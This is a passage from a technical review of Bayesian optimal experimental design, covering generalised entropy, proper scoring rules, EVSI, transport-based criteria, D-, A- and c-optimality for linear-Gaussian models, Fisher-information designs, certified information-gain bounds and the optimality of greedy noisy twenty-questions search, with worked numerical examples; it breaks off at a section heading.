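Bect and Zhu prove that concavity is still necessary but no longer sufficient when the target has infinitely many values. In one of their counterexamples, the measure is the sum of p(1 − p) over every point on the number line, where p is the probability of that exact point. If the prior is a smooth curve symmetric about zero, no single point has positive probability, so the measure is zero. If an instrument then reveals the target's size but not its sign, every reading leaves two equally likely points and raises the measure to ½, even though the measure is concave.

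Generalised entropies with non-negative losses never increase on average, whatever the set of target values. After seeing the outcome, the experimenter could still take the action that was best under the prior, and the average loss would then equal the expected loss under the prior. Choosing the best action for each outcome cannot increase that average. For finitely many target values, Bect and Zhu also prove the converse, that every non-negative concave measure is the generalised entropy of some decision problem. DeGroot had shown this for continuous measures. It remains open whether, for infinite sets, every non-negative measure that never increases on average is a generalised entropy.

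### From the final decision to the design policy

Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, derive the design problem by starting from the final decision and working backwards. After N experiments, the experimenter has the history h_N and takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. An experimenter who expects to act optimally later should therefore choose the policy with the lowest *expected future loss*:

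$$\mathrm{EFL}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h_N \mid \pi)}\Big[ \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid h_N)}\big[\ell(a, \theta)\big] \Big].$$

The minimum is inside the average over histories because the action can depend on the data. If the experimenter had to commit to an action in advance, no experiment could reduce the loss. The expression in large brackets is the generalised entropy of the final posterior, so this is the general problem of minimising expected posterior uncertainty, with H_ℓ as the measure of uncertainty. Rossa and colleagues note that Lindley in 1972 and Dawid in 1998 had already formulated the choice of a single design this way.

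Their main theoretical result shows that the two problems are equivalent, and it uses the idea of a *scoring rule*. A scoring rule s(q, θ) is a penalty for a forecaster who announces the distribution q when the truth turns out to be θ. The rule is *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by announcing what they actually believe:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[s(p, \theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[s(q, \theta)\big] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

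The log loss is a proper scoring rule, but the similar-looking penalty 1 − q(θ) is not. Under this penalty, a forecaster who is 75% sure of rain expects to lose 0.375 by saying so and only 0.25 by announcing that rain is certain.

By the theorem, a policy that minimises expected posterior uncertainty for a proper scoring rule is Bayes-optimal for any loss whose generalised entropy equals the rule's expected penalty for an honest forecast, and at least one such loss exists. Conversely, every loss that meets the theorem's technical conditions yields at least one proper scoring rule, and hence a measure of uncertainty that favours the same policies.

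The proof consists of two constructions:

- **From a loss to a scoring rule.** Ask the forecaster for a belief q, take the action that would be best under q, and charge the forecaster the resulting loss. A dishonest forecast can only lead to an action that is no better under the forecaster's real belief, so the rule is proper. The expected penalty for honesty is the least achievable expected loss.
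- **From a scoring rule to a loss.** Let the action be the announcement of a distribution, and let the loss be the penalty. Because the rule is proper, announcing the posterior is optimal, and its expected loss is the posterior's uncertainty.

Under either construction, uncertainty equals the least expected loss for every possible history. Their averages are therefore equal for every policy, so the same policies minimise both.

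The theorem requires the expected losses and penalties to be finite. It also requires a best action to exist for every belief, and a way of selecting one that is regular enough for the averages to be well defined. The loss may also depend on the history, for example by including the price of the experiments. The equivalence still holds, but minimising expected posterior uncertainty might no longer be the same as maximising the expected reduction in uncertainty, because the prior uncertainty could vary with the policy.

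Choosing a measure of uncertainty is therefore equivalent to choosing a task, so the experimenter can specify whichever is easier. Rossa and colleagues prefer to specify the task's loss, partly because it lets them train a policy without computing posteriors.

### The value of an experiment

The expected reduction in generalised entropy has its own name in decision analysis, the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI):

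$$\mathrm{EVSI}(\xi) = H_\ell\big(p(\theta)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[ H_\ell\big(p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\big) \Big].$$

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the EVSI in the 1960s. When the loss is measured in money, the EVSI is the most that the experimenter should pay for the experiment. A regulator could use it, for example, to decide how many patients to enrol in a further trial before approving a treatment. The EIG is the special case in which the loss is the log loss.

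The EVSI is also the average, over outcomes, of DeGroot's measure of the information in a single result. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define this measure for any belief and any action, and call it the discrepancy between the two.

The solar system quiz shows how the EVSI can reverse a ranking based on entropy. Suppose the experimenter will use the answer to decide whether to certify the participant as an expert. Certifying a novice costs £1,000 and turning away an expert costs £100. If p is the probability that the participant is an expert, the generalised entropy is the smaller of 100p and 1,000(1 − p), and certification is worthwhile only when p is above 0.91. If the experimenter asks no questions, p is 0.5, so they turn the participant away, with an expected loss of £50.

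The medium question raises p to 0.75 after a right answer and lowers it to 0.125 after a wrong one. Both are below the 0.91 needed to certify, so the experimenter would turn the participant away regardless, and the question is worth nothing. A right answer to the hard question proves expertise, so the experimenter can certify the 10% of participants who give one. This reduces the expected loss from £50 to £40, so the hard question is worth £10. Ranking the questions by entropy reverses the order, since the medium question leaves 0.70 bits and the hard one 0.89. No set of questions could be worth more than £50, the value of knowing for certain whether the participant is an expert.

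Some pairs of experiments have the same ranking under every loss. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) builds on David Blackwell's work from the 1950s. Blackwell called one experiment *sufficient* for another if its outcome, perhaps with some added randomness, can be used to simulate the other's outcome without knowing the target. Someone with a reliable answer to the size question can simulate the unreliable version by reversing the answer 10% of the time, so the reliable answer is at least as good for every decision. Neither the size question nor the parity question can be used to simulate the other, and the same is true of the medium and hard quiz questions, so the ranking within each pair depends on the task.

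Ginebra argues that any valid measure of the information in an experiment must respect this ordering and be zero when the outcome is independent of the target. He shows that some measures meeting these requirements cannot be written as a prior uncertainty minus an expected posterior uncertainty, so DeGroot's approach does not cover every valid measure.

### Entropy as the default

Lindley's aim of knowledge for its own sake suits a scientist who measures a physical constant and can't list everything that other people will later do with the result. José Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) showed that this aim fits within decision theory if the decision is which distribution to report. If the scientist's reward for the report is smooth, encourages honesty, and depends on the report only through the probability it gave to the true value, then the reward must be logarithmic.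 The expected gain from an experiment is then the EIG, up to a constant factor.

The condition that only the probability of the true value counts is called *locality*, and the case for entropy as a default depends heavily on it. If the target turns out to be 10, a report that split its probability equally between 10 and 11 gets the same reward as one that split it equally between 10 and 0. This is reasonable if the values are just labels for rival hypotheses, but not if they are doses of a drug, because a dose that is wrong by 1 unit is usually less harmful than one that is wrong by 10. Kerrigan and colleagues' objection to mutual information is essentially an objection to locality.

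Rossa and colleagues add that general-purpose measures such as Shannon entropy do not reflect how useful information is for a particular task. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) considers a doctor who must choose a treatment for one patient and can first obtain more data on how other patients responded. The query with the largest EIG might improve predictions only for patients unlike this one, or for a treatment that is very unlikely to be the best. In an example with three options, such a query hardly changed the probability that each option was best, whereas a query chosen to be informative about which option was best made the decision much clearer.

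Their criterion is the expected information gain about which option is best. It is closer to the doctor's problem than the ordinary EIG, but it is still measured in bits. If two treatments are almost equally effective, finding out which is slightly better could provide nearly a full bit but make little difference to the patient. The EVSI would account for how small that difference is.

The choice of target can matter as much as the choice of loss. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) compares how much information a sample provides about a model's parameters and about a future observation. When observations are independent given the parameters, they provide relatively little information about a future observation, and the gap between the two amounts grows rapidly with the sample size. A thousand readings from a noisy instrument can determine the average reading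 very precisely, but the next reading will be just as noisy as the others.

Entropy offers some protection when the eventual use of the data is unknown. An experiment with almost no expected information gain produces posteriors that barely differ from the prior, so it cannot help much with any decision that has bounded losses. But an experiment with high expected information gain can also be of little help with a particular decision, as the medium quiz question shows. When the experimenter can state the loss, even roughly, the decision-theoretic argument favours using it. Choosing entropy also means choosing a loss, since the equivalence theorem shows that it amounts to using the log loss.

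### Criteria based on transport distance

Some recent criteria still measure how far the data are expected to move a belief, but replace the KL divergence with a distance that depends on the target's values. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another, as if each were a pile of material that takes more work to move further. Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2025), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, choose the design that maximises the expected distance between the prior and the posterior. In the example with four values, an answer to the size question moves half of the probability by about 10 units, for an average of 5, while an answer to the parity question moves half of it by 1 unit, for an average of 0.5. The criterion therefore ranks the size question higher, although both questions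 have the same EIG.

Helin and colleagues want to reconstruct images with many pixels from indirect measurements. They warn that maximising the EIG can, in an extreme case, reconstruct a single pixel perfectly and leave the rest of the image very uncertain. Suppose an image has two independent pixels, each with a Gaussian prior of variance 1. Design A reduces the variance of one pixel to 0.0001 and reveals nothing about the other, while design B reduces both variances to 0.1. For independent Gaussian pixels and squared distance, Helin and colleagues' criterion is 2σ(σ − σ′), summed over the pixels, where σ and σ′ are a pixel's standard deviations before and after the data.

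| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain (bits) | 6.64 | 3.32 |
| Total variance left | 1.0001 | 0.2 |
| Expected squared Wasserstein distance | 1.98 | 2.74 |

The EIG of design A is twice that of design B because each tenfold reduction in a standard deviation adds 3.3 bits, however small the standard deviation already is. Total variance and the Wasserstein criterion both favour design B. Total variance is one of many criteria that depend only on the covariance matrix, the table of the components' variances and covariances. Dawid and Sebastiani (1999), in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design*, work out which of these criteria are coherent and describe the decision problems that give rise to them.

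Kerrigan and colleagues propose a related criterion, *mutual transport dependence*. It compares the same two distributions of target and outcome as mutual information does, but uses a transport cost that the experimenter can adapt to the errors that matter. A version that considers only the target, *target transport dependence*, is the same as the criterion of Helin and colleagues when the cost is a power of the distance.

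One test was to locate a signal source on a line with a single sensor. The EIG was highest with the sensor at the centre of the prior, but the reading there showed only how far away the source was, not on which side, so the posterior had two separate peaks. The transport criterion placed the sensor about 1.3 units to one side, which left a single peak or a sharply concentrated posterior. Kerrigan and colleagues also prove that, for squared distance and a suitably regular prior, target transport dependence is at most a constant multiple of the EIG. A design that scores highly on it must therefore have a high EIG, although a design with a high EIG may score poorly on it.

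Rossa and colleagues object that the transport approach does not amount to minimising a loss over later actions. For example, the parity question moves the belief by 0.5 units on average but does not improve the best guess under absolute error. The objection is weaker for target transport dependence. With a fixed prior and finitely many target values, a large enough constant minus the posterior's distance from the prior is a non-negative concave function of the posterior, so by Bect and Zhu's result it is the generalised entropy of some decision problem. But the loss depends on the prior and may not match any decision someone actually faces.

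## Linear models with Gaussian noise: the best design can be computed in advance

In most models, the uncertainty left after an experiment depends on the outcome, so the experimenter has to average over outcomes to compare designs. The main exception is linear models with Gaussian noise, where the remaining uncertainty is the same for every outcome and the experimenter can work out the best design before taking any measurements.

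A model is linear when each expected outcome is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities and the design sets the weights. For a straight line a + bx, the unknowns are the intercept a and the slope b, and a measurement at position x gives them weights 1 and x. With the unknowns collected in a vector θ and the weights of the i-th measurement in a vector fᵢ, the model is

$$y_i = f_i^{\top}\theta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

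The errors εᵢ are independent, and the experimenter knows their variance σ². The prior is Gaussian, with mean m₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀.

### Why the outcomes do not affect the uncertainty

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is the sum of the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood, plus a constant:

$$\log p(\theta \mid h_N) = \text{const} - \tfrac12 (\theta - m_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta - m_0) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i - f_i^{\top}\theta\big)^2.$$

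This is a quadratic function of θ, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Its covariance depends only on the terms that contain θ twice, and expanding the squares shows that no outcome appears in those terms. The outcomes multiply θ only once, so they affect only the mean:

$$\Sigma_N = \Big(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N f_i f_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad m_N = \Sigma_N\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}m_0 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i f_i\Big).$$

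For a single quantity measured directly, the formula reduces to adding inverse variances. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, the variance after n readings is 1/(1 + n), whatever the readings are.

An adaptive policy therefore cannot beat the best static design. Whatever the outcomes, the policy uses some list of N designs, and the final covariance is the same as if that list had been fixed in advance. No list leaves less entropy than the best one, so the policy's average entropy over histories cannot be lower either. The same argument holds for total variance and any other measure that depends only on the covariance.

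Adapting the design can still help under other measures. Suppose an inspector must pass or fail two machines and can take three noisy readings. After one reading of each, the variances are equal, but the third reading is more useful on the machine whose estimate is closer to the pass mark. The result also requires a known noise level. If σ² is unknown, widely scattered readings suggest a noisy instrument, and the posterior becomes wider.

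### Information gain as a determinant

The entropy of a Gaussian belief about several quantities is ½ log₂ det(2πeΣ). The determinant, det, is a single number that grows with the volume of the region in which the belief is concentrated. Because every outcome leaves the same covariance, the expected posterior entropy is simply the entropy of Σ_N, and

$$\mathrm{EIG} = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\det \Sigma_0}{\det \Sigma_N}.$$

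The prior covariance is fixed, so maximising the expected information gain means minimising the determinant of the posterior covariance, as *A brief note on the Bayesian D-optimality criterion* (2022) proves.

The gain from one further measurement has an even simpler form, which follows from the outcome-entropy version of the EIG. If Σ is the current covariance, the experimenter predicts the next outcome with variance fᵀΣf + σ². Someone who knew θ would predict it with variance σ². The difference between the two Gaussian entropies is

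$$\mathrm{EIG}(f) = \tfrac12 \log_2\Big(1 + \frac{f^{\top}\Sigma f}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The ratio fᵀΣf / σ² is the predictive variance due to uncertainty about θ divided by the variance due to noise. Each reading of the same quantity reduces fᵀΣf, so the next reading gains less information. With prior and noise variances of 1, the first three readings gain 0.5, 0.29 and 0.21 bits. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) applies the same formula to regression and notes that observations in uncertain directions gain more than repeats in directions already well measured.

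### Fitting a line with two measurements

Suppose an experimenter wants to fit a line and can take two measurements at positions between −1 and 1. The intercept and slope have independent standard normal priors, and the noise variance is 1. For measurements at x₁ and x₂, the inverse of the posterior covariance is

$$\Sigma_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & x_1 + x_2 \\ x_1 + x_2 & 1 + x_1^2 + x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det \Sigma_2^{-1} = 3 + 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

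The prior determinant is 1, so the gain is half the base-2 logarithm of this determinant. If we fix one position, the determinant is a U-shaped function of the other, so it is largest at an end of the range. Measuring at opposite ends gives a determinant of 9, and measuring twice at the same end gives 5.

| Positions | Information gain (bits) | Variance of intercept plus variance of slope | Variance of the line's height at x = 1 |
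|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.161 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.792 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

A first measurement at either end gains 0.792 bits. After a measurement at −1, a repeat there would gain only 0.368 bits, while a measurement at 1 would gain another 0.792, because the first reading doesn't reduce uncertainty about the height at 1. Two measurements at 0 give no information about the slope.

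The last column ranks the designs differently. Someone who only needs the height of the line at x = 1 should take both measurements there.

### A, c and D

Statisticians were choosing designs for linear models long before Lindley's paper. Kirstine Smith published optimal designs for fitting polynomials in 1918, and Jack Kiefer's work in 1958 led to the practice of naming the criteria by letters. The columns of the table correspond to three of them:

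- **D-optimality** minimises the determinant of the covariance, which is equivalent to minimising expected posterior entropy.
- **A-optimality** minimises the trace, the sum of the variances. This is the least expected squared error for someone who has to guess every component of θ.
- **c-optimality** minimises the variance of one chosen combination of the unknowns, such as the height at x = 1.

The classical versions leave out the prior. They replace the posterior covariance with the covariance of the ordinary least-squares estimate, which is the inverse of the *information matrix* Σ fᵢfᵢᵀ/σ². This inverse does not exist if there are fewer measurements than unknowns. The Bayesian versions add the inverse prior covariance to the information matrix before inverting it, so they can compare even designs that measure a line only once.

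D-optimality and A-optimality agree on the two-measurement line, but for the earlier two-pixel image only A-optimality favours measuring both pixels. As with the EIG, rescaling the unknowns does not change the D-optimal design, but Huan and colleagues note that it can change the best design under the other criteria. If the slope is expressed per centimetre instead of per metre, its variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and barely contributes to the sum of variances that A-optimality minimises.

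### Solving for the best plan

Finding the best list of measurements is a combinatorial problem. With 17 possible settings and 20 measurements, there are about 7.3 billion ways to allocate the measurements. The standard remedy is to let the experimenter assign each candidate setting i any fraction wᵢ of the total effort, as long as the fractions add up to 1. The information matrix per measurement is then

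$$M(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i f_i f_i^{\top}.$$

The log determinant of the posterior precision matrix is concave in the design weights, so maximising it is a convex problem and any local maximum is global.

Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a set of weights is D-optimal exactly when it minimises the largest variance of any prediction over the candidate settings. With p unknowns and n measurements, the prediction variance averaged over a design's own measurement points is always pσ²/n, so the largest prediction variance cannot be lower than that. A design that reaches this bound is therefore D-optimal. For a line with half the measurements at each end and no prior, the prediction variance is (1 + x²)σ²/n. Its largest value is 2σ²/n, and a line has two unknowns, so the design is D-optimal.

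*cvxoptdes* (Chau, Segers and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that solves the weighted problem as a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem for which fast general-purpose solvers exist. The package then converts the weights into whole numbers of measurements by swapping points until no swap improves the design.

One of their examples is a test of car engines with two settings, spark advance and torque. The model has six coefficients, and excluding combinations that could damage the engine leaves 17 candidates. The optimal design gives weight to only eight of them. Rounding those weights to whole numbers of measurements, 20 in total, gives a design 99.6% as efficient as the weighted one. No whole-number design can be more efficient than the weighted optimum, so any other 20-measurement design could gain at most 0.4 percentage points of efficiency.

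The package can also add a constant to the diagonal of the information matrix, which has the same effect as an independent Gaussian prior on each coefficient.

### Gaussian processes

The same results apply when the target is an entire function, such as the temperature at every point on a surface. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A *kernel* k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at x and x′, and usually decreases with distance. If K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, the gain is

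$$\mathrm{EIG} = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det\big(I + K/\sigma^2\big),$$

where I is the identity matrix. The line is the special case k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. For measurements at −1 and 1, the determinant is again 9.

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) points out that finding the best set of points exactly is NP-hard, but greedy selection achieves at least a constant fraction of the best gain. By the chain rule, the gains of the individual steps add up to the determinant formula. *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses this identity for functions that change over time, where repeated readings at one place keep providing information at a steady rate because the old readings go out of date.

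Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, emphasise that when a Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, choosing each point after seeing the previous result produces exactly the same sequence as choosing all the points in advance. Refitting the kernel after each reading makes the choices depend somewhat on the outcomes, but in their tests on a sphere it changed little, because the refitted length scale applied to the whole surface.

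They also found that the rule concentrates measurements at the edges of a region, where there are fewer neighbouring points to reduce the variance. In two-dimensional tests, 56–58% of the points it chose were within 0.05 of an edge of the unit square, compared with 20% for a standard evenly spread design. The evenly spread design reconstructed four test functions better.

Jarl and colleagues corrected the edge effect and then directed more measurements to places where the estimated function changes rapidly. On one two-dimensional function, the edge correction alone reduced the accumulated error by 7.4% relative to a rule that always measures at the point farthest from the existing ones, and both changes together reduced it by 44.5%. The result that adaptation gains nothing still holds, because it assumes that the function is a draw from the prior. The kernel in these tests assumed equal smoothness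 everywhere, but the function was flat in most places and steep in a few.

### Nonlinear models

Suppose a drug's concentration t hours after a dose is e^(−θt), where θ is the unknown rate of elimination, and a blood test measures the concentration with Gaussian noise. The expected reading is no longer a weighted sum of unknowns, so the posterior is not Gaussian and its width depends on the reading. Adapting the sampling times to earlier readings can therefore help. For example, a low early reading suggests fast elimination, so the next sample should be taken sooner.

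The usual substitute for the exact covariance is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the likelihood distinguishes θ from nearby values. With Gaussian noise, it is the squared rate of change of the expected outcome with θ, divided by σ². In a linear model this rate of change does not depend on θ, and the Fisher information is the information matrix above. In the drug example it is

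$$\mathcal{I}(\theta, t) = \frac{t^2 e^{-2\theta t}}{\sigma^2},$$

which is largest at t = 1/θ. The best time to take the sample therefore depends on the quantity the sample is meant to reveal.

Huan and colleagues describe several ways round this problem. *Local* design uses a best guess for θ, *minimax* design prepares for the worst case, and a third approach averages a criterion over a prior. Suppose patients are equally likely to have a rate close to 1 per hour or close to 4. The table shows how much of the highest possible Fisher information each approach obtains from one sample:

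| Approach | Sampling time (hours) | If the rate is 1 | If the rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 1 | 1 | 100% | 4% |
| Worst case | 0.25 | 28% | 100% |
| Average of the logarithm of the information | 0.4 | 53% | 77% |
| Average of the information itself | 0.99 | 100% | 4% |

Averaging the information itself gives almost the same design as assuming an elimination rate of 1, because the information is much larger when elimination is slow, so those cases dominate the average.

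### The case against Fisher-information designs, and for them

Rainforth and colleagues make several objections. A design based on a point estimate ignores uncertainty about the quantity the experimenter is trying to learn, and accounts only for the model's behaviour near that estimate. In the drug example, Fisher information measures how well a sample distinguishes a rate of 1 from 1.1, but not how well it shows whether the patient belongs to the slow group or the fast one. In adaptive experiments, the information from successive measurements adds up only if the estimate stays fixed, yet the purpose of adapting is to revise it. An experimenter who averages over a prior has already specified a full Bayesian model.

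The last of these approaches is the easiest to defend. Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, explains that the D- and A-criteria, averaged over a prior, are large-sample approximations to the expected information gain and the expected squared error. With plenty of data, the experimenter is still approximately optimising the Bayesian objective, using a formula that needs no posteriors and can often be evaluated exactly. The approximation can be poor with only a few measurements and a broad prior, which is also when choosing the design carefully matters most.

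A second justification for using Fisher information needs no large-sample argument. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie, 2019) starts from Bernardo's setting, in which the scientist reports a distribution, but replaces the logarithmic reward with a proper scoring rule based on the slope of the log density. The best design then maximises the trace of the Fisher information, averaged over the prior.

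The line-fitting example shows a serious weakness in this criterion. Its value there is the sum of 1 + x² over the measurements, so measuring twice at 1 scores the same as measuring at −1 and 1, although two readings at one position cannot separate the intercept from the slope. If the upper limit of the range were raised from 1 to 1.1, the criterion would put every measurement at 1.1. Overstall proves that this can happen across a broad class of models whenever too few settings share the highest score.

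Prangle and colleagues fix the criterion by adding an imaginary adversary, who re-expresses the unknowns in the linear combinations that make the design look worst. The experimenter's best response is to maximise the determinant of the average Fisher information, one of the Bayesian forms of D-optimality. This determinant is zero for two measurements at the same position. On a model of how the body processes a drug, their method was at least ten times faster than competing methods and gave a sensible design. The Fisher information must still be easy to compute.

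### Certified bounds outside the Gaussian case

For nonlinear models, *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) uses the determinant formula to calculate bounds on the EIG instead of its exact value. These bounds can be understood through the outcome-entropy form, in which the EIG is the entropy of the outcomes minus their entropy when the target is known.

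Two facts about entropy are enough. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Among all distributions with a given Fisher information, here calculated from the slope of the log density with respect to the outcome, the Gaussian has the lowest. Each entropy in the EIG therefore has a ceiling and a floor, both of which are logarithms of determinants. Combining a ceiling for one entropy with a floor for the other gives

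$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\det \Sigma_{\text{signal}}}{\det \Sigma_{y \mid \theta}} \;\le\; \mathrm{EIG} \;\le\; \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\det \Sigma_{y}}{\det \Sigma_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Σ_y is the covariance of the outcomes, and Σ_y|θ is their average covariance when the target is known. Σ_signal and Σ_noise are the corresponding matrices derived from Fisher information. The two limits are equal in the linear-Gaussian case.

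For a small example, let the outcome be θ + cθ² plus noise, with a standard normal prior and a noise variance of 1. The constant c controls how curved the relationship is. The version of the bounds that uses the model's derivatives gives a lower limit of ½ log₂(1 + 1/(1 + 4c²)) and an upper limit of ½ log₂(2 + 2c²):

| Curvature c | Lower limit (bits) | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
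| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1 |

Suppose another instrument measures θ directly with a noise variance of ½, which gives exactly 0.79 bits of information. This instrument is certainly more informative than the curved one when c = 0.25, but the bounds do not show which is more informative when c = 1.

If the experimenter picks the design with the highest lower limit, its gain falls short of the best possible gain by at most the difference between the best design's upper and lower limits. Doumbouya and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee that can be computed from the four matrices.

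This approach also takes less computation than simulating the gain of every design. The experimenter runs the model in advance to estimate the four matrices, then compares designs using only matrix algebra. Standard simulation methods need new runs for each candidate design, and the number of runs typically grows with the square of the sample size.

Doumbouya and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated flow whose equation they could vary from linear to strongly nonlinear. Each design specified which of 200 points to measure at a later time in order to infer the flow's initial state. The bounds coincided for the linear equation and moved apart as the nonlinearity increased. At full strength, one of their two families of bounds became almost uninformative with few measurements, although the other remained fairly tight. A version that uses a neural network gave tighter bounds in the strongly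 nonlinear case, but these are guaranteed only if the network's error is negligible.

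## Noisy yes-or-no questions: the greedy policy is exactly optimal

With a linear model and Gaussian noise, the experimenter can plan exactly because the outcomes never affect how much uncertainty remains. The outcomes do affect it when the experimenter searches for something by asking yes-or-no questions and some of the answers are wrong, but exact planning is still possible. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, proved that the greedy rule, which treats each question as if it were the last, gives the lowest possible expected posterior entropy after any number of questions.

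Suppose a 1-kilometre pipe has one leak, equally likely to be anywhere along it. An engineer can close valves to isolate any set of sections and pressure-test them to check whether the leak is in one of them. The test is wrong 10% of the time.

The target θ is continuous and the design is a set A. The truthful answer is "yes" if θ lies in A and "no" otherwise, but the experimenter sees only a noisy version of it, y. The distribution of y is f₁ if the truth is "yes" and f₀ if it is "no". Information theorists call this link between the truthful answer and y a *channel*. Jedynak and colleagues assume that f₁ and f₀ are the same for every question and that each error is independent of earlier ones.

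After an answer y, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief's density by f₁(y) inside A and by f₀(y) outside A, then rescales the whole density so that the total probability is 1. If the engineer tests the first half of the pipe and the result is positive, the density there becomes nine times the density in the second half.

### The expected gain from one question

The outcome-entropy form of the EIG makes the gain from a question easy to find. Let u be the probability, under the current belief, that the target is in A. The experimenter then predicts the answer with the mixture uf₁ + (1 − u)f₀. Someone who knew the target would know the truthful answer, so they would predict with f₁ if the target is in A and with f₀ if it is not. The difference between the two entropies is

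$$\varphi(u) = H\big(u f_1 + (1-u) f_0\big) - u\,H(f_1) - (1-u)\,H(f_0).$$

The formula depends on the belief only through u, so a question about a set with probability ½ gains the same amount whether the belief is spread evenly over the kilometre or concentrated in two narrow stretches.

For the pressure test, φ(u) = h(0.1 + 0.8u) − h(0.1), where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no result with probability q. The medical test in the earlier example had the same error rate, and the patient had a 10% chance of having the condition, so the gain was φ(0.1) = 0.211 bits. The gain rises to 0.412 bits at u = 0.25 and 0.531 bits at u = 0.5, then falls symmetrically.

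At u = 0 and u = 1 the experimenter already knows the truthful answer, so the gain is zero. Between those points φ is concave and reaches its maximum, C, at some probability u\*. This maximum is the *channel capacity*, which Shannon showed is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably. For the pressure test, u\* is ½ and C = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

### Why looking ahead does not help

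Let Vₙ(p) be the lowest expected final entropy that any policy can achieve from the belief p with n questions left. Jedynak and colleagues prove that

$$V_n(p) = H(p) - nC.$$

The proof works backwards from the end. With no questions left, the final entropy is H(p), so the formula holds for n = 0. Suppose it holds for n − 1 questions. If p′ is the belief after the next answer, then

$$V_n(p) = \min_A\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(p')\big] = \min_A\, \mathbb{E}\big[H(p')\big] - (n-1)C = H(p) - C - (n-1)C.$$

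The first equality is the Bellman equation, the general recursion for planning a sequence of choices. In the second, the term (n − 1)C comes out of the minimum because it depends on neither the question nor the answer. The remaining problem is to minimise entropy one step ahead, and any set with probability u\* solves it. The greedy choice is therefore optimal however many questions remain.

When 10% of answers are wrong, ten tests remove 5.31 bits of entropy on average. With lengths in metres, the entropy of the leak's position falls from 9.97 bits to 4.66, the same as if the leak were equally likely to be anywhere in a 25-metre stretch. Ten tests that were never wrong would narrow the leak's position to about 1 metre, and the engineer needs 19 of the unreliable tests to remove as much entropy.

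The chain rule gives a shorter proof. It writes the total gain from N questions as a sum of one gain per question. Each of these is at most C, so no policy can gain more than NC. The greedy policy gains exactly C from each question, so it achieves this maximum.

The same argument works for experiments other than yes-or-no questions. The greedy rule is optimal whenever the best one-step reduction in expected uncertainty is the same from every belief the experimenter could reach, because no choice made now can then make a later experiment more or less valuable. This reduction may change from step to step on a fixed schedule, as it would if an instrument became less accurate with age, but it must not depend on the belief. The repeated medical test does not meet this condition, because the value of the second test depended on the first result.

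The entropy of a continuous target can meet the condition because it has no lower limit and can keep falling by the same amount forever. Variance cannot go below zero, so its reductions have to shrink.

### Four channels

Jedynak and colleagues list the best probability u\* and the capacity C for four simple channels. The last column gives the capacity when the error rate ε is 10%.

| Channel | What happens to the truthful answer | u\* | C (bits) | C when ε = 0.1 |
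|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary symmetric | It flips with probability ε | ½ | 1 − h(ε) | 0.531 |
| Binary erasure | It goes missing with probability ε but is never wrong | ½ | 1 − ε | 0.9 |
| Z | "Yes" becomes "no" with probability ε; "no" is always correct | Below ½ | h(u\*(1 − ε)) − u\*h(ε) | 0.763 |
| Normal | It becomes a reading with Gaussian noise, centred on one value for "yes" and another for "no" | ½ | No formula | – |

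A missing answer does much less harm than a wrong one, because the experimenter knows which answers are missing. For the Z channel, with h in bits,

$$u^* = \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1 + 2^{\,h(\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}\big)}.$$

Suppose a leak detector never raises a false alarm but misses half of all leaks. The formula gives u\* = 0.4 and a capacity of 0.322 bits. The detector's result is reliable when the leak is outside the tested sections and random when it is inside, so the engineer should test sections whose total probability of containing the leak is slightly below ½. Testing sections with a total probability of exactly ½ would be only slightly worse, gaining 0.311 bits.

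### Two optimal policies

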